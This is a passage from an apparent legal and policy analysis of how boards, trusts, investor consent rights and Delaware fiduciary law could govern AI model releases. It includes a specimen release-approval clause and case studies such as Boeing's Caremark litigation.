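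The worry about the founders and employees is stronger than before. They are the people most likely to disagree with the trustees over a launch that managers want. If founders and employees can together override the trust, the trustees have to consider how strongly they can oppose managers before that happens. An override needs an organised vote, so it would probably take too long to decide a single release, but it could determine who controls later ones.

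Making a trust like this too secure also carries risks. Unilever once accepted an independent board to protect the social mission of its ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's. The law scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" however much they damaged Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Trustees with irrevocable control of Anthropic's board could block safe and useful models for poor reasons, or appoint directors who were careless about risk. Giving people with less to gain from a launch the power to override the trustees would address this problem with less danger to the trust's independence.

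### Does the trust oversee AI safety?

The trust will have more power once enough founders leave, but to Mowshowitz it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members might be very good at choosing honest, competent directors and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe.

The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was an AI safety specialist, but none of the four trustees serving in October 2026 is known mainly for work in that field. Shah runs a global health organisation, Bernanke is an economist and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in October 2026 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the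 trust*.

These backgrounds are still useful for some release decisions. Fontaine and Stubbs could help judge who should get a model that can break into computer systems. Bernanke may notice economic effects that an AI researcher would miss. The trustees would still need someone who can find a flaw in the company's tests for deception, but they could hire advisers or use their right to request an outside review.

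The directors matter more, because they would cast the votes. Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, Chris Liddell is a former White House official, and Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix. According to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed for its share sale. The trust elected both, so its choices already affect who reviews safety and risk for the board. However, the committee controls releases only if the board has also given it that power.

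Because a single stockholder, the trust, elects most of the company's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. She cannot choose the directors the trust elects, but she now helps run a process that independent directors would normally handle.

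According to the public record, the trust has appointed directors and given advice. Its trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, which would give the trustees a regular place to state concerns in public. But there is no public case of the trust removing a director, or of the directors it appointed outvoting the others to stop a launch. Anthropic may have avoided such conflicts because its managers and trustees mostly agree, or because the trustees choose not to press their objections. To tell which, outsiders would need evidence beyond the trust's appointments and published comments, such as minutes showing what the trustees asked for before each major release.

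## Can investors' consent rights serve as a model for a release veto?

Investors' consent rights are a useful model for wording a release veto, but a poor guide to how often to use it. Venture investors routinely hold written vetoes over a company's biggest decisions, and their contracts specify who must consent, by what majority, and whether silence counts as consent. But these vetoes cover rare, easily defined events such as share issues, and they protect people the company can compensate with money.

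### What investors can block

Investors in a young company usually buy preferred stock, which has rights that the founders' common stock lacks. These rights include protective provisions.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade group, publishes model documents that most American deals start from. The 2023 edition of its model charter, NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, requires the preferred stockholders' consent before the company does any of the following, though some items are optional:

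- merges, sells itself or dissolves
- changes its charter or bylaws
- issues shares that rank equal to or above the investors' own
- pays dividends or buys back shares, with some exceptions
- borrows more than a set amount
- changes the number of directors or how many votes each has

The parties choose what share of the preferred stock is needed for consent. The threshold is often more than 50%, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, but a lead investor sometimes insists that the majority include its own vote, which gives it a veto. Not replying has the same effect as refusing, so when a majority is required, the company cannot go ahead if holders of 45% consent and the others never reply.

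Ordinary product launches are not on the list. The closest item is an optional ban on creating or distributing cryptocurrency without the board's approval, which can include the approval of the investors' directors. The drafters noted that some investors feared managers might avoid the ban by launching a token personally, and suggested that managers sign a similar promise. A release veto that binds only the company could be avoided in the same way if an employee can publish a model's weights from a personal account.

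The item on sales covers an exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets, and a drafting note suggests naming important intellectual property. A developer might therefore need its investors' consent to license its only valuable model exclusively to another company. It probably would not need consent to publish the weights, because publication gives nobody an exclusive right.

Other matters need approval from a board majority that includes at least one director elected by the investors, under the customary clause described by JD Supra. These matters often include hiring and dismissing executives, entering a new line of business, and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. A release might count as such licensing, but a company that sells access to its models every day could argue that a launch is ordinary business.

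In Britain, investors usually negotiate a list of reserved matters in a shareholders' agreement. The list typically includes new shares, large debts, the annual budget and changes to the nature of the business.

| | US protective provisions | US investor-director approval | British reserved matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | Preferred stockholders as a group | The board, including one or more investor directors | A set majority of investors, or their director |
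| Usual threshold | More than half of the preferred stock | A board majority that includes the required investor directors | Whatever the agreement sets |
| What silence does | Blocks the action | Blocks the action | Blocks the action, unless the agreement treats silence as consent |

The NVCA charter requires the investor director's vote only while such a director is serving, so the rest of the board can decide alone when the seat is empty. A release right that depended on one director would also need a rule for vacancies, which can last months, as one did at Anthropic.

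Investors' freedom to refuse also depends on whether they consent as stockholders or through a director. The NVCA's drafting notes point out that stockholders can generally refuse in their own economic interest, while a director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders. A safety body that held a release veto as a stockholder would therefore be freer to refuse than a director it had elected.

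### How investors use these rights

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003), the best-known study of venture contracts, examined 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms. Investors had a majority of board seats in 25% of cases and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority. Investors held most of the stockholder votes in 53% of the investments, or 69% if managers missed their targets.

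These figures help explain why investors want vetoes, since in many deals they could not outvote the founders. The study did not report how many contracts contained protective provisions. The best evidence that these provisions are common now is that the standard forms include them. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes these forms as the industry benchmark and says they have become ubiquitous over the past five years.

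Kaplan and Stromberg also found that control often depended on the company's performance. In one deal, investors would get three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a set level. In another, the founder could veto a sale of the company for three years, as long as the company achieved at least 80% of its planned revenue and profit.

Investors often use their rights to bargain. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) gives large investors the first chance to buy new shares, but notes that the parties often waive this right and negotiate who gets the shares. It adds that investors still regard the right as a key term because it gives them a "negotiating position". Outsiders cannot easily count how often a veto changed a deal, since a company that expects a refusal may never ask for consent.

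A board could bargain with a release veto in the same way, by asking for stronger safeguards in return for its approval.

### The 61% rule in Anthropic's earlier charters

The 61% rule in Anthropic's earlier charters was an unusual form of investor-director approval because either the investors' director or 61% of the board could approve the matters it covered.

On a full board of five, 61% means four votes, because three votes are only 60%. On a board of seven, it means five. The investors' director could not block a proposal alone, and needed one ally on the smaller board or two on the larger one.

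When the investors' director was absent, the rule let the other directors go ahead if they had more votes than usual. A company could copy this for releases by requiring a yes vote from the chair of its safety committee or, failing that, from five of seven directors. No one person could then block a launch or delay it by being unreachable.

There is no evidence that the confidential list of these matters included model releases. It more likely covered the financial and staffing decisions that investors usually care about, but outsiders could not check. By October 2026, according to loops, the charter instead let Anthropic make certain share issues without the approval of the investors' director, but if it did, the investors received anti-dilution protection, meaning better terms for converting their shares.

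Any remaining investor vetoes at Anthropic may have ended with its public share sale in November 2026. Under the NVCA's model agreement, most of a company's promises to investors end immediately before such a sale.

### Can a contract take the decision away from the board?

A board can always reserve release decisions for itself. A company faces a legal difficulty when it gives someone else a veto, because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise.

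The leading case concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company, which signed an agreement in 2014 giving its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most company decisions. The agreement also limited the board's control over its own size, membership and committees. A pension fund that owned shares sued about nine years later.

In February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the fund, holding that such limits on the board had to be in the charter (Morgan Lewis, *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents*, 2024). In a similar case that year about the company N-able, the same judge wrote that arrangements outside the charter are invalid if they deprive a board of "a significant portion" of its authority. A veto over all of an AI developer's releases would probably deprive its board of that much authority, because releasing models is much of the business.

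Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024. It lets a company agree by contract with current or future stockholders not to take specified actions without the consent of named people or bodies. The contract may not conflict with the charter or include anything that would be unlawful in the charter, and the company must get something in return. The section also covers older agreements, but not lawsuits that were already under way, so the Moelis case continued.

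On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. The outcome depended on whether the agreement was void, meaning it never had legal effect, or voidable, meaning a court could cancel it if somebody objected in time. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that the court asked whether the company had any lawful way to adopt the same terms. The company could have put them in its charter, so they were at most voidable, and the fund had missed a time limit based on a three-year statute.

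The court did not decide whether the vetoes were valid. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court also avoided ruling on the substance of section 122(18). A developer that wants to give a stockholder a release veto by contract can now rely on that new section. A stockholder who objects should sue promptly, because the same time limit could apply.

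Section 122(18) covers contracts with stockholders, so it would not directly help a developer that wanted to give a veto to an outside safety institute, though selling the institute a single share might solve this. Morgan Lewis notes that the new section does not change the duties directors owe the company when they sign or carry out such a contract. Some contracts therefore include a "fiduciary out", which lets the board ignore a promise if keeping it would breach those duties. In a release contract, a fiduciary out could let directors release a model despite a veto whenever they concluded that their duties required it.

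### Charter, bylaws, contract or policy

Where a company writes down a release right determines who can remove it.

| Where the right is | Who can change it | What can happen if managers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board and stockholders together, sometimes with a separate vote for one class of stock | A court may order them to stop, or treat the action as invalid |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board alone | As for the charter |
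| Contract | The company and the other party, or a set majority of investors | The other party can sue for a court order or money |
| Board resolution | A majority of the board | The board can discipline them |
| Company policy | Whoever the policy names, often managers | Usually only internal discipline and bad publicity |

A release veto is safest in the charter, but only if it also covers changes to the charter. The NVCA list requires investors' consent for such changes. Without that protection, the people who wanted a launch could amend the charter to remove the veto and then release the model.

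A charter is also public. Morrison Foerster's *Maintaining the Balance of Power* (2024) reports that some managers have pushed to move investors' vetoes from the charter into a contract to keep them off the public record. Moving them makes little difference to investors, who have their own copies, but a similar move would matter more for a release right meant to reassure the public.

Investors can also give up contractual rights quietly. Under the NVCA agreement, the company and a specified majority of investors can waive most terms, and the waiver binds the investors who disagreed. A safety body that held a release veto alongside ordinary investors could lose it through such a waiver unless the contract named that body and required its consent to the waiver.

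Some consent rights depend on the vote of a particular director. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015), the Court of Chancery held that such a right has to be in the charter, because section 141(d) allows directors unequal voting power only if the charter provides for it. Section 122(18) mentions directors among the people whose consent a contract can require, so it may have loosened this requirement, but putting the right in the charter is still safer.

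In the British case *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992), the House of Lords held that a company could not validly promise never to increase its share capital, but that its shareholders could promise each other how they would vote. British reserved matters therefore work best when the shareholders themselves sign the agreement.

### A specimen release clause

The clause below adapts investors' drafting to releases. It is an illustration and would need a lawyer's attention before any company used it.

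> 1. The company may not give anyone outside it access to a Covered Model, directly or through anyone else, until the board has approved that access. A Covered Model is one that has exceeded the stated level on a listed test of dangerous abilities, or has not completed the listed tests.
> 2. Access for selected users, general access and publication of the weights each need separate approval.
> 3. Managers must give the board all test results, a list of unfinished tests, the planned users and safeguards, and any written objections from staff.
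> 4. Approval requires a majority of the directors in office, including a majority of those who are not employees.
> 5. A request lapses if the board has not approved it within ten working days of receiving these documents, but managers may ask again.
> 6. Staff may give existing users a repaired version before a vote if tests show no new dangerous abilities and the board receives the results that day. They must withdraw it after ten working days unless the board approves it.
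> 7. An approval expires if the release has not begun within 60 days, or if a later test shows greater dangerous abilities.
> 8. Staff must immediately end any access that breaches this clause.

**Trigger.** Applying the clause to past releases shows what it would catch.

| Release | Would the board have to vote? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing test in India, 2022 | Yes, if it used a version of GPT-4 that had exceeded the level or not finished the tests |
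| ChatGPT, 2022 | Probably not, if its model had passed the tests |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Probably not, because flattery would not be a listed danger |
| Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners, 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5 for general use, 2026 | Yes, if its hacking abilities exceeded the level |

The words "or through anyone else" matter in the first case because Microsoft ran that test. The clause covers models that have not finished the tests because managers could otherwise avoid a vote by not testing. It does not cover internal use, so Anthropic could still have given its own staff access to Mythos Preview without a vote.

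The draft has a serious gap, because it does not specify who decides whether a model is covered. Investors have the same problem with contracts that release money in stages. Foley & Lardner reports growing disputes over them, including over who decides whether a company has really launched a "version 2.0" product. The firm recommends objective, auditable criteria. A release clause should include such criteria and name somebody outside the product team to apply them.

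The fixed list of files determines when the ten days begin, but it cannot guarantee that the tests were good. A director who doubts the tests can vote no or ask for more work.

**Threshold.** Suppose a board has seven directors, two of them employees. Approving a release takes four votes, including three from the five outside directors, so any three outside directors can block it. If one of the five resigns, approval still takes three outside votes, so any two of the remaining four can block it. A company that doesn't want this could require a fixed share of the outside seats and fill vacancies quickly. The rule belongs in the charter because it gives some directors' votes extra weight.

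A request expires after ten days so that it doesn't stay open while the evidence changes. If it gets no answer in that time, it does not count as approved. Managers can ask again the same day, but they cannot force a vote.

An optional term in the NVCA agreement lets a company sell new shares first and offer existing investors their portion within 30 days of the sale. This works because an investor who buys later can end up with the same percentage of the company. The emergency exception for releases covers only tested fixes for existing users, because a later vote cannot undo an attack that exploited a faulty fix.

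Investors' right to buy new shares lapses if they do not respond within 20 days. The company then has 90 to 120 days to sell the shares to someone else, and if it does not, the investors' right revives. The specimen similarly makes approval of a release expire after 60 days, so managers cannot launch in June based on a vote in January. The 60-day limit is a guess, and a company whose tests become outdated faster should choose a shorter one.

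In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), a company issued promissory notes without getting an investor's required consent. The court refused to cancel the notes because money could compensate the investor and cancellation might have bankrupted the company. The NVCA's drafters responded with optional wording that makes any unapproved action void. Declaring a release void would not recall published weights, so whoever enforces the veto has to get a court order before publication.

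### Where the comparison fails

Investors use their vetoes to protect their own money, so they have a reason to read the documents, and they can sue if the company ignores a veto. The people a dangerous release might harm usually don't have the documents or a contract that would let them sue.

An investor can also trade its consent for better terms or sell its shares to the company, which is reasonable when only the investor's money is at stake. A safety body should bargain for more tests or stronger safeguards, but if it accepted money for its consent, it would be giving up other people's protection.

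Investors who hold a release veto may have conflicting interests. The NVCA agreement expressly allows venture funds to invest in a company's competitors, so a fund with shares in two AI developers could delay one company's model to help the other. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *BVCA publishes new versions of its model investment documents* suggests limiting what strategic investors, which often work in the same industry, can see when they have a conflict of interest. But investors need to see the test results to judge a release.

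Giving a foreign investor a veto over a model's release could also lead to a government review of the investment if the model counted as critical technology. The NVCA agreement includes optional language for US national security rules that treat involvement in decisions about the "release" of critical technology as a sensitive right.

Investors' consent rights also tend to end at the wrong time for a release veto. Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors give up most of their control when a company does very well, and 95% of the financings had terms for converting the investors' shares into ordinary ones, almost always at a public offering. A release veto may matter most at that point, when the company has its most capable models and the most customers.

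The largest difference is that a release veto would apply far more often than investors' consent rights. The 119 companies in Kaplan and Stromberg's study had completed 358 rounds of venture funding, or about three each. A developer that updates three models every two weeks makes 78 changes a year. If each change required a vote and took a director four hours to study, studying them all would take nearly eight working weeks.

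A share issue also has a clear beginning, while a model can change through retraining, new instructions, a different safety filter or a connection to another tool. Requiring consent only for "major" changes would mean fewer votes, but would lead to arguments about which changes are major.

A board could handle frequent updates with a conditional veto like the founder's veto over a sale. Managers could release updates without a vote as long as regular test results stayed below a set level and no serious incident had occurred in the past year. If either condition failed, each update would need approval until the board was satisfied. While both conditions held, directors could save their votes for new models, new groups of users and downloadable weights.

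## Does a release right change directors' legal liability?

A release right does not change the legal test that Delaware courts apply to directors, but it affects what they know about a release and whether they make a decision about it. Directors who receive safety reports and respond to them are well protected, even if a release goes badly. Directors are much easier to sue if their board has no way of hearing about dangerous releases.

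### Why courts rarely punish a decision

If directors harm their company by breaching their duties, the company has a claim against them. A stockholder can bring that claim on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. Because directors normally decide whether their company sues, the stockholder must first ask them to act or give specific reasons why they could not judge the claim impartially. People injured by a release cannot use these rules and would have to sue the company under other laws.

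The business judgment rule protects directors who make a decision. Courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A stockholder can overcome this presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. Without that showing, the court does not ask whether the decision was wise.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing the sale documents. The legislature responded the next year with section 102(b)(7), which lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of their duty of care. Most large companies now have such a clause. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal profit.

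A board that approves a model after barely looking at the test results may breach its duty of care, but the directors would usually owe damages only if a stockholder showed that they had acted in bad faith.

### How the duty of oversight developed

The Caremark duty applies to complaints about what directors failed to notice or stop. It is named after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. When the Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the stockholders' suit in 1996, the judge explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists, even if nothing has yet made them suspicious.

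In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty and recognised two kinds of claim. In a no-system claim, the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system. In an ignored-warning claim, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it. The court treated both as breaches of the duty of loyalty. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors can therefore be liable even if the company's charter excuses breaches of the duty of care. But the stockholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

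For years, hardly any of these claims survived a motion to dismiss. That changed in 2019 with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which followed a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was caused by Blue Bell's ice cream. Food safety was central to Blue Bell because it made only ice cream. Yet according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no process for discussing the subject. Managers had dealt with food safety and government inspectors, but the court held that this did not amount to a reporting system for the board.

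An AI developer whose main products are its models is in a similar position. Even an excellent internal safety review does not give the board a reporting system if the directors never hear the results.

Later in 2019, the Court of Chancery let an ignored-warning claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a company testing a cancer drug. Under the trial's rules, only tumour responses confirmed by a later scan counted, but managers included unconfirmed ones in the published results. The directors allegedly saw reports showing this and did nothing. The court held that directors must actively monitor compliance with the rules most important to the business. A developer's board would have a similar problem if it read that staff were counting failed safety tests as passes.

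### Boeing's missing safety reports

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Stockholders sued the directors over the company's losses.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim against Boeing's directors. At this stage, the court had to accept the stockholders' well-supported allegations as true. They alleged that before the 737 MAX crashes, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the full board did not discuss it regularly. Managers were not required to report on safety to the board, and their occasional reports were mostly favourable. According to the stockholders, some managers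 had also seen warning signs that never reached the board.

The stockholders also claimed that the directors had ignored a warning. The directors' first call about the Lion Air crash was optional and took place more than three weeks after it. They accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and left the fleet flying.

The case ended in a settlement of $237.5 million, the largest Caremark recovery in Delaware at the time, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). The directors' insurers paid all of it. Boeing had attributed more than $20 billion in losses to the grounding of the aircraft, so the company recovered about 1% of them. Two stockholders objected that the directors should contribute something or express regret. Zurn understood the wish but pointed out that nobody had found the directors liable.

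At the hearing, the stockholders' lawyer said the claim about the period before the first crash would have been very hard to prove. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger, because by then the directors had a reason to act. They were in much the same position as a board with a right to reverse a release, because the aircraft was already in use, grounding it would have been expensive, and managers wanted it to keep flying.

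Boeing also agreed to governance changes lasting four to five years. Its safety committee would consist only of independent directors, and the chief safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year. Staff had to send the committee certain safety complaints and important correspondence with the aviation regulator. These are notification rights, and none requires board approval for a new aircraft.

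The 2023 McDonald's case extended the duty to officers. Stockholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. The Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. A head of safety who deliberately kept dangerous test results from the board could therefore be liable. Section 102(b)(7) lets charters excuse senior officers' breaches of care, but not in derivative suits.

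### Are directors safer knowing less?

Some directors may worry that every safety report they receive creates evidence against them. This worry has some logic, since directors can't ignore a warning they never received. A second suit against Boeing's directors tested this reasoning.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Stockholders obtained the Boeing board's papers, and 95 pages of their complaint made allegations about the reports the board had received. They argued that nearly every update on manufacturing problems was a red flag.

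Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August. She repeated the defendants' remark that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and would not treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

| | Before the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Before the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
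| Full board's discussion of safety | Not regular | At every meeting |
| Reports from managers | Occasional and mostly favourable | Frequent, with defects and planned remedies |
| Result in court | The claim survived, and insurers paid $237.5 million | The judge dismissed the claim |

The same judge reached opposite results in two cases about the same company, and the board won the case in which it had known more. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier disasters killed hundreds of people, while the later accident caused only minor injuries. But her 2026 reasoning depended on what the board had received and how managers had responded.

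The directors' worry is still partly justified. A board with a good reporting system is fairly safe from liability if a particular warning does not reach it, and Zurn discounted several alleged red flags because nothing showed that Boeing's directors had known about them. Directors face more risk if they receive a clear report that the company is breaking the law and ignore it. But they can remove most of that risk by responding, since courts presume that a response to a warning was in good faith.

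The response does not have to work for directors to meet this standard. Boeing's managers told a board committee in 2023 that their efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying tasks had not yet produced meaningful improvement, but Zurn still regarded this as a risk that management was handling. Directors could meet such a standard even if managers reported the same problem every year with a new plan. The Caremark duty is therefore a good reason to give a board information, but it does little to ensure that the board uses it well.

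### What AI laws require from boards

A claim that directors ignored a warning is much easier to bring if the warning concerned a violation of the law. None of the three main sets of rules for the most capable AI models requires a board vote before each release.

| Rules | What the developer must do | What they ask of the board |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model | Directors must receive employees' internal safety disclosures at least once a quarter |
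| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No vote before a release |
| EU Code of Practice, which developers may choose to sign | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report on a model by the time of release | A board committee or another suitable independent body should oversee risk management |

SB 53's most important rule for directors requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, although the rule does not mention directors. Releasing a model when the framework forbids it can therefore break the law. Without the statute, the same release might only have broken a voluntary promise.

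The effect depends on how the company writes its framework. A rule that safeguards must block 95% of certain requests gives stockholders a definite standard to cite, unlike OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. A company can also loosen its framework before a launch, though SB 53 requires it to publish and explain the change within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

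The quarterly disclosures give California developers' boards a limited notification right. The company must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns. If one of them reports that a planned launch would violate the framework, the company must tell the directors, but possibly not until months after the launch.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have considerably strengthened oversight claims against directors, because such a release would have been illegal even if it complied with the company's framework. The governor's amendments removed the ban.

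### One launch under three rights

Suppose a California developer's framework forbids releasing a model unless its safeguards block 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. In the final tests, they block 80%. Managers launch the model anyway, the state fines the company, and alarmed customers cancel contracts worth $300 million. A stockholder sues the directors for these losses.

If the board had an approval right, the directors received the results and voted for the release. The business judgment rule protects them if they studied the results and honestly believed, on their lawyers' advice, that a new filter would bring the model within the framework. If they voted without reading anything, they were probably grossly negligent, but the charter usually excuses them from damages.

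Directors can be liable if they approve a launch to beat a competitor, knowing that it would break the law. Delaware directors may not choose to break the law, however profitable it is. The usual example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs while the board went along. An approval right makes this claim easier to prove because the vote shows who agreed to the launch.

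Under a notification right, the directors received the results ten days before the launch and never discussed them. The stockholder can argue that they ignored a specific warning of a legal violation, which then caused the loss. This is probably the strongest of the three claims, except for a claim that directors knowingly voted to break the law. The stockholder would still have to show that the directors consciously neglected their duty rather than merely overlooked an attachment. If the notice described the 80% result as a problem that managers were fixing before launch, a court might well treat it as only a caution.

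Directors can protect themselves by discussing the notice, even if they let the launch proceed. The business judgment rule covers inaction only when directors considered the matter and chose not to act. The minutes should record what they asked and why the answers satisfied them.

If the board has no right at all, the directors may first learn of the problem from the news. In that case they cannot have ignored a warning, so the stockholder would have to bring a no-system claim. The lack of a release right would not be enough to prove that claim, because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over how they monitor a company. Regular safety reports and a committee that questions staff would normally defeat the claim, but a board with neither would look much like Blue Bell's.

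Directors who knew about a launch and said nothing are in roughly the same legal position under a veto or delay right as under a notification right. A stockholder suing them could add that they had an easy way to stop the launch. But having a power does not automatically create a duty to use it, so their failure to use it would mainly be evidence of how seriously they took their role.

Directors who can reverse a release face more legal risk from ignoring that right as evidence of harm accumulates. If they learn a week after launch that an attacker has used the model, and they leave it running without discussion, their inaction would resemble the Boeing board's between the two crashes.

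Managers may also bypass an approval right, as Microsoft probably did with its Bing test in India. Directors who did not know about the bypass would not be liable for approving the release. Their liability would instead depend on whether they had a working reporting system and what they did after finding out.

### Three limits on oversight claims

The stockholder's case would be much weaker if the launch had been legal. Delaware courts distinguish violations of the law from business risks, which directors may choose to take. Zurn quotes one judge who wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Another court noted in 2022 that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

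This distinction leaves a large gap for AI, because a release can be extremely dangerous without breaking a specific law, and much of the harm may come from criminals who misuse the model. A Delaware court might treat that danger as a business risk, even if the directors discussed it at length and badly misjudged it.

The warning must also be about a problem similar to the one that caused the disaster. Boeing's directors had heard about loose debris in aircraft, but debris did not cause the 2024 accident. Similarly, a warning that a model's hacking safeguards often fail would probably support a claim over a cyberattack, but a warning that the model flatters its users would not.

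Finally, a successful claim does little for the victims, because damages go to the company. The directors' insurers may pay those damages, and most directors will never personally pay for a bad release, though the prospect of a long and embarrassing lawsuit can still influence them.

### Suing a public benefit corporation's directors

Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit and other people's interests. Under section 367, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less.

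At the $83 price of Anthropic's November share sale, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, an amount many pension funds could easily afford. The threshold is far higher in a large private company such as OpenAI, which was worth about $500 billion when it reorganised in October 2025. A 2% stake would then have cost about $10 billion. Outsiders who think OpenAI has broken its safety promises would do better to complain to the two attorneys general who made agreements with it.

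Even a qualifying stockholder may not recover damages. Under section 365(c), directors without a conflict of interest do not act disloyally or in bad faith just because they fail to balance these interests properly, unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter clause under section 102(b)(7) can therefore excuse them from paying damages. The stockholder could still ask a court to block a launch, but would have to know about it in time.

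A Caremark claim does not depend on the balancing duty, so a shareholder with only a few shares can probably still bring one against a public benefit corporation's directors. If a release broke the law, a Caremark claim would usually be more promising than a claim under the balancing duty.

### What stockholders can learn from the minutes

Stockholders need documents to show what directors knew. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The first Boeing suit relied heavily on records obtained this way. If board minutes never mention safety, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight so that they could prove it.

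In March 2025, Delaware limited stockholders' inspection rights mostly to formal records. Stockholders can normally get board and committee minutes, but not directors' emails. They must describe the records they want with reasonable precision, and the records must relate specifically to their purpose in asking. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to provide an equivalent.

The new list also includes materials given to the board "in connection with actions taken". An approval vote is clearly an action, so a stockholder investigating a disastrous release could ask for the test results behind it. A notice that the directors received and never discussed is less clearly covered. The change may make an ignored notice harder to discover, even though ignoring a notice creates more legal risk than voting to approve a release. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, the stockholder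 can usually demand emails and other papers.

A board can prepare for both possibilities by keeping each release notice with its minutes and noting who reviewed it. These records help directors who did their work and give directors a reason to do it.

### AI lawsuits and the debate in 2026

As of June 2026, no final Delaware decision had applied Caremark to a failure of AI governance, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The known suits against directors of AI companies concern how the companies trained their models, not the decision to release them.

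| Company | What stockholders allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The board ignored warnings that the company was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints | Filed in a California federal court; no reported ruling |
| Apple | Directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material to develop AI services | Filed in a California federal court; no reported ruling |
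| CVS Health | The company misled investors about how its use of AI affected its business | A New York federal judge let part of the case proceed |

The complaints described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* and *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* both allege violations of existing law, so they fit the Caremark cases better than a complaint about a legal but reckless launch would. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* describes a different kind of suit, in which investors are suing over what the company told them rather than how its directors supervised it.

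Claims about misleading statements may be the greater danger for a listed AI developer. Investors' federal claims over Boeing's statements survived motions to dismiss in 2024, but the oversight claim over the same accident failed. If a company told investors that its board could halt any unsafe release, but managers routinely launched models without telling the board, investors might sue over that statement without having to prove that directors breached their duty of oversight.

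Commentators disagree about how far Caremark should reach. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards already face legal exposure if their companies deploy self-improving AI. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post in The D&O Diary, argues that the duty applies once a company uses AI to manage its material risks. Both are plausible accounts of what directors should supervise, but a plaintiff would still have to prove bad faith under either.

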